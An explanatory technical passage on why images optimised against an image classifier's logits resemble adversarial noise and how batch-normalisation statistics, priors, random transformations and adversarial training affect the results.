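# Why images optimised against a classifier's logits look like adversarial noise, and how batch-normalisation statistics are used to correct them

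## Classifiers, input gradients and batch normalisation

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as the 1,000 classes (brown bear, volcano and so on) of the ImageNet photograph collection. Researchers can also hold a trained classifier fixed and gradually change an image's pixels until the score for a chosen class is very high. They do this to find out what the network responds to (feature visualisation) or to make images resembling its training data when the data are unavailable (model inversion). Without further constraints, the classifier puts the finished image in the chosen class with near-certainty, but a person sees noise or repeated texture. One common correction uses the means and variances of the network's internal activations on training images, which many networks already store in their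 batch-normalisation layers. A penalty pulls the activations of the synthetic images towards those stored values.

### From pixels to logits and back

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. Call the list $x$. A classifier with fixed weights is a function that turns $x$ into $K$ numbers $S_1(x), \dots, S_K(x)$, one per class. These raw scores are the logits. They have no fixed scale and may be negative. The softmax turns them into probabilities:

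$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training lowers the cross-entropy, $-\log P_y$, where $P_y$ is the probability given to the correct class $y$. In this example, the cross-entropy is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

To lower it, training needs to know how the loss changes with each weight. Backpropagation supplies this by applying the chain rule backwards from the loss through one layer after another. The same calculation can go one step further and give the derivative with respect to each pixel, which ordinary training has no use for. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the pixel derivatives to visualise the classes of an ImageNet classifier. With the weights fixed, they looked for

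$$\arg\max_x \; S_c(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$$

where the second term discourages large pixel values. One update step, with step size $\eta$, is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\bigl(\nabla_x S_c(x_t) - 2\lambda x_t\bigr)$$

Here $\nabla_x S_c$ has one entry for each pixel value in the image, giving the rate at which the logit rises as that value rises. The procedure is called logit maximisation. Simonyan and colleagues started from an all-zero image and added the average training image at the end; others start from random noise. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) reconstructed photographs from a network's internal representation of them. They added momentum, so each step also includes a decaying share of the earlier ones.

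Simonyan and colleagues maximised a class's logit rather than its probability, because the probability can also rise when the other logits fall. When they tried maximising the probability, the images were less distinct. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports the same preference but offers a rival explanation, that the softmax makes the optimisation harder. Both effects are visible in the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits, which is $P_c - 1$ for the chosen logit and $P_k$ for every other one. Each step pushes the other logits down, and the steps shrink as $P_c$ approaches 1. However, the inversion method DeepInversion, which Yin, Molchanov and colleagues introduced in *Dreaming to Distill* (2019), minimises a classification loss such as cross-entropy.

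### Adversarial examples and the image prior

Pixel gradients have a second use. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would produce a wrong label $l$ of their choosing:

$$\min_r \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \;\; x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

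where $f$ returns the network's label and $m$ is the number of pixel values. They named the results adversarial examples. In one set, AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, labelled every altered photograph "ostrich", although the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A single gradient step can be enough. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raised the training loss $J$, that is, by $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$. With $\epsilon = 0.007$ this changed the label that another ImageNet network, GoogLeNet, gave to a photograph.

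The definition has hardly changed since, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input at a small distance from a real one. The noisy images produced by maximising a logit do not fit this definition, because they start from noise or a blank image, have no real photograph to stay close to, and do not look natural. Like adversarial examples, however, they contain patterns that strongly drive the output but in which a person does not recognise the class, so "adversarial-like" is a fair name for those patterns.

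Such patterns often have a high spatial frequency. Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness changes across an image: a clear sky is almost all low frequency, while pixels that alternate between black and white have the highest frequency a pixel grid can hold. Photographs are mostly low-frequency, with some high frequencies at edges and in fine texture. This suggests a simple remedy, an image prior, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation) along with large pixel values:

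$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{prior}}(x) = \alpha_{\text{tv}} \sum_{i,j} \Bigl[(x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2\Bigr]^{q/2} + \alpha_{\ell_2} \lVert x \rVert_2^2$$

For a colour image, the sum runs over each colour channel. The exponent $q$ affects whether the penalty blurs real outlines. With $q = 2$, a row of four pixels that alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, the clean edge 0, 0, 1, 1 has 1, and the smooth ramp 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 has only ⅓. The penalty therefore favours the ramp over the edge, which blurs outlines as well as reducing noise. With $q = 1$, the edge and the ramp have the same total variation. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that $q = 1$ left isolated spikes in their reconstructions, and that $q = 2$ removed the spikes but washed the image out. According to *Feature Visualization*, blurring the image at every step has the same drawback, because it amounts to penalising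 each frequency component more heavily as its frequency increases.

The prior also contains no information about the network's training data, so it would be the same for a classifier of birds and a classifier of X-rays.

### What a batch-normalisation layer stores

A convolutional network slides small filters across its input. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel, and the individual values are activations. Training proceeds in batches, small groups of images that pass through the network together. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) proposed a layer that rescales each channel using the statistics of the current batch, with the aim of speeding up training. A network with this layer and a few accompanying changes matched the original network's accuracy on ImageNet in 14 times fewer training steps.

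For one channel, the layer pools the activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ over all images in the batch and all positions in each image. A batch of 32 images with 14 × 14 positions gives $n = 6{,}272$. It then computes

$$\mu_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i, \qquad \sigma_B^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - \mu_B)^2, \qquad y_i = \gamma\,\frac{a_i - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

where $\epsilon$ is now a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learns for each channel.

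In this form, training mode, the output for one image depends on which other images happen to share its batch. That is acceptable in training but not afterwards, when, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the output for a sample should depend on that sample alone, and there may be only one sample anyway. So the layer also keeps a running mean and a running variance for each channel, and in inference mode it uses those in place of $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B^2$. The update rule in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm*, part of a widely used software library for neural networks, is

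$$\mu_{\text{run}} \leftarrow (1 - m)\,\mu_{\text{run}} + m\,\mu_B$$

with a "momentum" $m$ of 0.1 by default (here $m$ no longer counts pixels, and this momentum has nothing to do with the one in gradient steps). The running variance follows the same rule, except that the batch variance entering it has $n - 1$ in the denominator. The two start at 0 and 1.

A channel with the four activations 1, 3, 5 and 7 has a mean of 4 and a variance of (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. The activations could come from four images with one position each, or from a single image with 2 × 2 positions. In training mode, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the outputs are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If this is the first batch, the running mean moves from 0 to 0.4. The variance with $n - 1$ in the denominator is 20/3, or 6.67, so the running variance moves from 1 to 0.9 + 0.667 = 1.57.

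Suppose that after training, the running mean and variance are 3.8 and 6. Someone then optimises a batch of synthetic images, and the channel's activations become 37, 39, 41 and 43. In training mode, the outputs would again be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, because the new values have the same spread around their own mean, so the outputs would not show the change. Inference mode subtracts 3.8 and divides by √6, which gives outputs from 13.6 to 16.0, far outside this channel's usual range. The layer does not prevent this, because with fixed statistics it only applies a fixed linear rescaling. But the stored mean can be compared with the new batch's mean of 40, and statistics matching uses the difference as a penalty on the images.

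Yin and colleagues describe batch-normalisation layers as storing the history of the data seen in training. That history consists of only two numbers per channel, a mean and a variance, pooled over all classes and positions. It leaves out correlations between channels. Ioffe and Szegedy considered normalising channels jointly, which requires the full covariance matrix, but rejected this because it takes too much computation. The training images also don't count equally. With a momentum of 0.1, the latest 22 batches, or some 5,600 images at 256 per batch, account for about 90% of the running mean. This probably helps inversion, since those images passed through network weights close to the final ones.

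Some networks have no such record. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) proposed computing the mean and variance over all the units of a layer for a single input. If four units have activations of 1, 3, 5 and 7 on one image, layer normalisation gives the same four outputs as before, but the mean of 4 is computed from that image alone. The computation is the same in training and in use, so the layer doesn't need to accumulate an average and keeps only its learned scale and shift.

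### Measuring the results

Accuracy on the inverted network is how often the network used to make the synthetic images classifies them as the intended class. It is almost worthless as evidence, because the optimiser raises it directly. Yin and colleagues inverted ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, with their own method and with DeepDream, an older method that relies on the image prior alone, and both sets of images scored 100%.

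Cross-network accuracy measures how often networks that had no part in making the images recognise them. Four other ImageNet classifiers recognised between 6.7% and 28.0% of the DeepDream images. That is poor, but random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so even these images contain something that other networks can detect. High cross-network accuracy may, however, reflect patterns that networks share and people do not use. Szegedy and colleagues altered handwritten digits to fool one small network, and a second network with layers of a different size misclassified 20.3% of them. Random noise of greater amplitude caused no errors in the second network.

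Zero-shot recognition by CLIP is a similar check, but it uses a model trained quite differently from an ImageNet classifier. OpenAI trained CLIP on images paired with captions. It classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a volcano", without any training on the particular list of classes. However, CLIP has adversarial examples of its own, and it can classify an image based on only a texture or a fragment.

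Two common scores for realism both depend on Inception, another ImageNet classifier. The Inception Score is

$$\exp\bigl(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(P(y \mid x)\,\Vert\,P(y))\bigr)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The score is high when Inception is confident about each image and the images as a set cover many classes; with 1,000 classes it runs from 1 to 1,000. Yin and colleagues report 6.2 for DeepDream images and 178.0 for BigGAN, a generator trained on real photographs. The formula contains no real images, however, so a thousand images that each fooled Inception about a different class would get a near-perfect score.

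The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does make the comparison with real images. It takes Inception's internal features for a real set and a synthetic set, with means $\mu_r, \mu_s$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_r, \Sigma_s$, and computes

$$\lVert \mu_r - \mu_s \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_s - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_s)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

Lower FID scores are better, and reliable estimates take thousands of images. FID is also harder to interpret for statistics matching, because it compares means and covariances of network features, and the method optimises feature means and variances. An improvement in FID is therefore partly an improvement in what was optimised, even though FID and statistics matching usually use different networks.

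Student accuracy is a test of how useful synthetic images are for knowledge distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a trained one (the teacher). If the student learns from synthetic images alone and then classifies real ones well, the images must have carried much of what the teacher had learned. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Data-Free Knowledge Transfer*, when defining substitute training data, that the images need not look like anything. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Yin and colleagues describe the images from a rival method called DAFL as unrecognisable, yet these trained a student to 92.22% accuracy, against 95.42% for its teacher. Accuracy also depends on how the student is trained. With one set of 140,000 synthetic ImageNet images, a student reached 68.0% after 90 passes, and 73.8% after 250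 passes with an added technique that blends training images together.

Human ratings, in which people name the class or judge how real an image looks, are the only direct measure of recognisability. They are slow to collect and vary with the question asked. People can also rate an image poorly because it is faithful to the network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. For a model this simple, the most damaging perturbation is known exactly. It is the sign of each weight, so an image of it directly shows what the model uses. Adding it to the digits raised the error rate to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a person would not readily connect this image with 3s and 7s.

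## Maximising a logit with no constraint on the image

The best-known demonstration is in *Feature Visualization*, where Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert started from random noise and optimised the image to maximise the activation of one part of GoogLeNet. That part can be a class logit, but most of the article's images use a channel in an inner layer. With no constraint on the image, they got noise and fine repeating patterns that the network responded to strongly. Tuning the step size did not prevent this. After long optimisation, the images showed some of what the chosen part detects in photographs, but the fine patterns still dominated.

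Earlier results looked better or worse than this, depending on the details of the method. The images that Simonyan and colleagues made with a penalty on large pixel values contain dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, often with several views of the object at once. They did not report how confident the network was about these images. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) repeated the procedure with small changes, starting from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and following the gradient of the softmax probability until AlexNet was 99.99% confident. The images were mostly unrecognisable. Adding a penalty made them more recognisable and the network slightly less confident.

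Nguyen and colleagues called such pictures fooling images, and they made most of theirs without gradients. An evolutionary search mutated images at random and kept the one with the highest confidence for each class. When it mutated individual pixels, the median confidence on ImageNet was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had reached 99%. In a second version, a small network generated each image by turning pixel coordinates into colours, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. This raised the median to 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Many of these images contain a feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control. In many of them, deleting some copies of a repeated element lowered the confidence a little.

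### A classifier does not learn how probable an image is

Since a search without gradients also finds fooling images, part of the cause must lie in the classifier itself. Nguyen and colleagues' main hypothesis is that training teaches it the probability of a class given an image, and never the probability of the image. For a perfect classifier, Bayes' rule would give

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,p(c)}{\sum_k p(x \mid k)\,p(k)}$$

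where $p(x \mid c)$ is how probable the image $x$ is among images of class $c$. Only the ratio of these likelihoods matters. Take two equally common classes, volcano and bear. A photograph with a likelihood of 10⁻³ under "volcano" and 10⁻⁵ under "bear" gets a volcano probability of 0.99. A patch of static with likelihoods of 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻³⁶ gets 0.999999, although nobody would ever photograph it. So even a perfect classifier would prefer the static. A real one has had no training on static at all, and its output there is whatever its weights happen to give.

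Fixing a logit at some value also puts only one condition on an image's 150,528 pixel values, which generally leaves a 150,527-dimensional surface of images with that logit. Photographs of volcanoes occupy a tiny part of that surface, and the objective doesn't favour them over the other images on it.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that it takes little searching to find noise that a network classifies confidently. They gave 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. It assigned some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they took random noise and added a single gradient step towards a chosen class, which succeeded 75.3% of the time on average. A radial basis function network, whose confidence falls off with distance from learned centres, made no errors on the noise images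 from the digit test. Ordinary classifiers lack that property, so the result is good evidence for this explanation.

Adding a class for rubbish images only partly fixes the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to reject random noise without error, but noise plus one gradient step still fooled it. Nguyen and colleagues retrained AlexNet with 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class, and the median confidence for newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also classified 45 of 70 recognisable pictures drawn by the same kind of small network as fooling images, so it had largely learned to detect the drawing method. For handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining did not make the network any harder to fool.

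But this explanation doesn't account for the fine patterns in the images, because a smooth grey blob can be as improbable as static.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues' account of adversarial examples explains why a faint pattern is enough. Suppose that a logit is simply a weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values, $S = w \cdot x$, and that every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. Now change each pixel value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign. Every change raises the logit, by

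$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 1.5$$

If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the logit typically moves by

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 0.004$$

The aligned change is 388 times as effective, although each pixel moves just as far. Ten such steps change each pixel by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raise the logit by 15. If a rival class's logit stays the same, this multiplies the odds relative to that class by more than 3 million. The advantage depends on the size of the image. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, one step would raise the logit by only 0.03.

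The result is a picture of the weights, which looks like noise if their signs vary erratically from one pixel to the next. For a linear classifier, the size penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used would not change this. The image that maximises $w \cdot x - \lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$ is $w / 2\lambda$, so the penalty affects only the contrast.

Deep networks are not linear, and some experiments suggest that linearity does not fully explain adversarial examples. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero, so the network as a function is made of linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a small adversarial change crosses many of these pieces, more than a change in a random direction does. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) finds support for the linear explanation in controlled experiments,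 but notes that linear classifiers do not always have adversarial examples. These objections matter less for logit maximisation because it recomputes the gradient at every step, so the linear approximation only needs to hold over a short distance.

The sum in the example equals the step size times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. According to *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026), adversarial training penalises this quantity.

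A more serious limit is that the arithmetic would be the same if the weights formed a smooth picture of a volcano. It therefore explains why the logit rises so easily but not why the patterns are so fine, which must be due to the gradient.

### The checkerboard in the gradient

Most convolutional networks shrink the image as it passes through them. One way to do this is to move a filter two pixels at a time instead of one, which is called a stride of 2. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains the effect of this stride when the calculation runs backwards.

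Take a row of pixels and a filter of width 3 with a stride of 2. Output $j$ reads pixels $2j$, $2j+1$ and $2j+2$, so the gradient at pixel $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j g_j\, w_{i-2j}$$

where $g_j$ is the derivative of the logit with respect to output $j$, and the filter has only the weights $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$. Pixel 4 feeds outputs 1 and 2, whereas pixel 5 feeds output 2 alone. Along the row, the filter covers pixels alternately twice and once. In two dimensions the counts for rows and columns multiply:

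$$\begin{bmatrix} 4 & 2 & 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 4 & 2 & 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 & 2 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

If all the weights and all the $g_j$ are equal, the gradient is four times as large at some pixels as at their diagonal neighbours. Each step of gradient ascent adds this pattern, which repeats every two pixels, to the image. The gradient is less uneven with wider filters. With a width of 7, as in GoogLeNet's first layer, the counts are 16, 12 and 9.

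Training could in principle remove the pattern. Weights in the ratio 1:2:1 would do it, because a pixel covered twice would receive 1 + 1 and its neighbour 2. But this restricts which filters the network can learn, and Odena and colleagues found that image generators, which run the same operation forwards, do not fully learn such a balance. The gradient can also be uneven when the filter covers every pixel equally often. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2 × 2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1. With a stride of 2, it covers every pixel once, but one pixel in four gets a gradient of −1 while the rest get +1. The extreme case is a 1 × 1 filter with a stride of 2, which some layers of the widely used ResNets contain. It passes a gradient back to only a quarter of the positions (*Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators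 can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, 2023).

Max pooling, another way of shrinking the image, keeps only the largest value in each small window. In the backward pass, the pixel that held that value receives the whole gradient, whereas average pooling would give each pixel in a 2 × 2 window a quarter. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how steeply the gradient's strength falls as spatial frequency rises in ResNet-50. High frequencies jumped at each max-pooling step, and replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced them. A copy of the network with random, untrained weights had much the same profile, even though it had learned nothing that its gradient could reflect.

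It is less clear how much of the noise in synthesised images comes from this. Herdt and colleagues replaced all but the first strided convolution in ResNet-50 with a smoother kind of downsampling. The gradients became less noisy and ImageNet accuracy barely fell, from 76.15% to 76.05%, so the network does not need the checkerboard to classify well. But they measured gradients in inner layers, on real images, and did not synthesise any. Odena and colleagues did synthesise images, using DeepDream. The artefacts were severe when they applied the network at the same position in the image at every step, and weaker when they shifted the position between steps. Some of the remaining artefacts formed a less regular fine pattern, which they attributed to max pooling.

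*Model Stitching and Visualization* used gradient descent to reconstruct images from a network's activations, then used a second network to compare the reconstructions with the originals. The reconstructions scored relatively better when the second network also used strided convolutions. Two networks with the same kind of downsampling may therefore give similar results for an image partly because they share the checkerboard artefact, which is a reason to measure cross-network accuracy on networks of different designs.

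### High frequencies that predict the label

Some fine patterns raise the logit because they correlate with the class in the training data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, which people see as almost the same as the original, and a high-frequency part, which they can barely make out. The paper shows eight test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from the high-frequency part alone and wrongly from the low-frequency part.

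They selected those eight pictures, however, and their broader test gave a more modest result. They trained networks on either the low or the high frequencies alone, then tested them on complete pictures. Depending on where they split the frequencies, test accuracy was between 61.7% and 77.1% for networks trained on low frequencies, and between 9.2% and 20.0% for those trained on high frequencies, where guessing gives 10%. The second range probably understates what the high frequencies contain, because the test pictures also included low frequencies, which were absent from those networks' training data. Still, the results give little support to the idea that these networks mainly learn fine patterns.

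Wang and colleagues also smoothed the filters in a trained network's first layer by mixing each weight with its neighbours. At the strongest setting, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 85.6% to 63.1%, while accuracy under a strong adversarial attack rose from 0.3% to 8.6%. This is consistent with the network relying on high frequencies for its accuracy, and with that reliance making it vulnerable to attack. However, they didn't retrain the network after smoothing the filters, so some of the lost accuracy may come from disrupting the trained weights rather than from removing high frequencies. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes a network that learned to rely more on edges. Its first-layer filters were smoother than an ordinary network's, and it was more robust to added noise, especially at high frequencies.

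Wang and colleagues found that networks with batch normalisation picked up more high-frequency information than those without. They suggest that normalisation evens out signals of different strengths, which makes weak high-frequency signals easier to learn. If so, the networks whose stored statistics are used to correct optimised images may also be more prone to producing high-frequency patterns in them.

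Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images are further evidence that the patterns are partly learned. A second AlexNet, trained from a different random start, gave the same label to about 64% of the images evolved for the first. The figure was about 19% between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. Both are far above chance for 1,000 classes, but the drop suggests that much of what the search finds depends on the network's design. These tests used the images with symmetrical, repeating patterns, so pixel noise might transfer less well.

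### Is the noise an artefact or part of what the network computes?

*Feature Visualization* says that its authors did not fully understand why the high-frequency patterns form, though they thought strided convolutions and pooling were an important part of the cause. Researchers have since learned more about the gradient, but they disagree about what it means.

Muzellec and colleagues treat the high frequencies as contamination. They found that the gradient predicted the effect of small image changes on the network's output almost as well after they removed its high frequencies. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They argue that a noisy gradient reflects sharp changes in the function the network computes, so a smoothed gradient describes a different, smoother network. They trained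 networks that differed only in how much the corner in the ReLU units was rounded off. On every dataset they tried, networks with sharper corners had gradients with a higher average frequency.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) gives a general reason to expect this. The derivative of $\sin(\omega t)$ is $\omega\cos(\omega t)$, so differentiating amplifies variation in proportion to its frequency. "Frequency" here means how quickly the output changes as pixel values change, which is not directly related to spatial frequency, or how quickly pixel values change across the image. Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the two with a theorem for data such as photographs, in which neighbouring pixels have similar values.

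The two positions are closer than they sound, since both trace the noise to the architecture, but neither establishes what causes it in synthesised images. The test by Muzellec and colleagues shows that high frequencies contribute little to a prediction near a real photograph. Logit maximisation, however, follows the unfiltered gradient for hundreds or thousands of steps and ends up far from any photograph, where a small contribution can accumulate. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained each network afresh, so the smoother ones may also have learned different things. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, do synthesise images, and they attribute the noise to both the high-frequency gradient and the network's use of signals that people do not notice, but they did no experiment to separate the two. For now, the most reasonable reading is that all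 four causes contribute, in proportions that nobody has measured.

### Raising a logit and raising a probability

The choice of objective also affects the image. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a class's probability depends only on how its logit compares with the others. Suppose the chosen class has a logit of 12 for one image and the other 999 classes each have 8. Its probability is about 5%. For another image, its logit is only 2 but the others are all −12, so its probability is 99.9%. If the logit measures the evidence for a class, the second image contains much less evidence for the chosen class.

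Maximising the probability of "malamute" may therefore remove Siberian husky features from the image instead of adding malamute features. A logit also has no upper bound, so the optimisation continues until something else stops it, such as a penalty or the limit on pixel values.

The rival explanation in *Feature Visualization*, that the softmax is harder to optimise through, has some mathematical basis. The gradient of $P_c$ is $P_c$ times the gradient of $\log P_c$, so at the start, when 1,000 classes are about equally likely, it is about a thousand times smaller. If small gradients were the problem, maximising $\log P_c$ should fix it, but *Feature Visualization* reports that this seemed no better than maximising $P_c$. That result counts against the rival explanation, at least in this simple form.

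They also note that probabilities become a sensible objective when combined with a strong model of real images. By Bayes' rule, multiplying $P(c \mid x)$ by the probability of the image, $p(x)$, which a classifier doesn't learn, gives $p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$. The image that maximises this product is the most probable image of class $c$.

### Penalties, random transformations and Fourier coordinates

Researchers have tried simpler ways to keep the noise out than a full model of real images. One is a frequency penalty, such as the total variation term of the image prior. In a row of pixels, squared differences penalise a wave with a wavelength of $L$ pixels in proportion to $4\sin^2(\pi/L)$. This is 4 for the finest possible pattern, which repeats every two pixels, and 0.038 for a wave of 32 pixels, so the fine pattern is penalised about 100 times as much for the same total energy. The penalty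 changes which image is optimal, but it is known to degrade real edges too. A bilateral filter, which blurs an image but preserves its edges, does slightly better. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) also criticises the loss of edges, and instead fixes the strength of each frequency at its level in natural images.

Random transformations work differently. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly, so the search maximises the average

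$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\bigl[S_c(\tau(x))\bigr]$$

over transformations $\tau$. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and then shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. This suppresses patterns that only work at an exact position on the pixel grid. The checkerboard from the width-3 filter is an example. If the image moves by 0 or 1 pixels at random in each direction, every pixel spends equal time at the positions with counts of 4, 2, 2 and 1, and its average is 2.25 everywhere.

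Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2019), in *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior*, measured how fragile such patterns are by adding adversarial changes to photographs and then transforming the results. One standard attack, by Carlini and Wagner, fooled the classifier VGG-19 every time on untransformed images. After a rotation of at most 0.1 degrees, which moves the corner of a 224-pixel image by less than a third of a pixel, it succeeded 37% of the time. After a rotation of up to half a degree, it succeeded 5% of the time. But a cruder attack with much larger, plainly visible changes succeeded 76% of the time after the larger rotation. Random transformations therefore remove delicate patterns but not strong ones. They probably also do little against repeated texture, since a convolutional network detects a patch of fur almost equally well wherever it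 is.

Fourier parameterisation leaves the objective alone and changes the coordinates of the search. Instead of pixels, the program adjusts the strengths $z$ of waves that add up to the image. It also scales each wave so that equal steps in $z$ produce the mix of frequencies found in photographs, with large changes at low frequencies and small ones at high frequencies. If $x = Az$, where the matrix $A$ performs the scaling and adds up the waves, a gradient step in $z$ changes the image by

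$$\Delta x = \eta\, A A^{\top} \nabla_x S_c(x)$$

Since $A$ is invertible, this is zero exactly where the ordinary gradient is zero. The change of coordinates keeps every optimum but changes the path the search takes to reach it.

A small example shows how much the path can matter. Suppose an image consists of one coarse wave of strength $l$ and one fine wave of strength $h$, and the objective is $l + h - (l^2 + h^2)/2$. The optimum is $l = h = 1$. In ordinary coordinates, both approach 1 at the same speed. Now scale the fine wave by 0.1, so that $h = 0.1\,z_h$. This factor scales both the gradient with respect to $z_h$ and the change in $h$ that each step in $z_h$ produces, so $h$ grows a hundred times more slowly. With very small steps, $h$ is only 0.05 when $l$ reaches 0.99. Stopping there gives a smooth image, although continuing a hundred times as long gives the same noisy optimum as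 before.

This depends on the scaling. Without it, a Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates (apart from a constant factor), and plain gradient ascent takes the same path in the rotated coordinates. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier representation with suppressing high-frequency artefacts, but their published algorithm combines unscaled coefficients, plain gradient steps and random transformations. Either the transformations suppress most of the artefacts, or their program includes a scaling that the published algorithm omits.

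In practice the search never reaches an optimum. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps for its images and reports that results kept improving as the number of steps increased exponentially. The paper does not determine whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also lead it to different local optima. With all other remedies switched off, the coordinates seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns, as the example above implies for any search that stops early.

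"Feature Visualization" (Olah et al., 2017) places the remedies for this noise on a spectrum, from weak to strong constraints on the image. With no constraint, everything that appears in the image comes from the network, but it may have little to do with how the network behaves on real photographs. Frequency penalties and random transformations come next, followed by learned priors, such as an image generator trained on photographs. The strongest option is to search the training set for images that activate the unit strongly, instead of synthesising one. Stronger constraints make the images more realistic, but they also make it harder to know what the images show about the network. A generator may add a dog's body because it has learned that dogs have bodies, even if the classifier only responds to the ears. Learned priors and training-set searches also require real images, or another model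 trained on them, which someone who has only the classifier does not have.

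## The same optimisation on an adversarially trained classifier

Running the same optimisation on an adversarially trained classifier tests how much of the noise comes from the learned weights. Adversarial training changes what the classifier learns but not its architecture, so if gradient ascent, strided convolutions and pooling were enough to produce the noise, it would appear with this classifier too.

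### Training against the worst nearby image

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average of the highest loss that a small change to each image can cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $L_\theta$ is the classification loss, and $\epsilon$ limits the length of the change $\delta$. The inner maximum can't be computed exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it by projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, then shrinks the total change to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer. After a few steps, an ordinary training step updates the weights using the altered image and its correct label.

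Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in this way, with $\epsilon = 3$ and seven PGD steps per image. A change of length 3, spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, moves each value by 0.0077, about as much as the change Goodfellow and colleagues used to fool GoogLeNet. Each weight update needs about eight backward passes instead of one.

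### What the search finds

To synthesise an image of a class, Santurkar and colleagues first fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the training images of that class, using the mean of each pixel value and the covariances between them. For ImageNet, they shrank the images fourfold before fitting. They started from a random draw from this distribution and took 60 PGD steps to lower the classification loss for the chosen class, without using an image prior. The image stayed within a distance of 40 from the start, or about 0.1 per pixel value.

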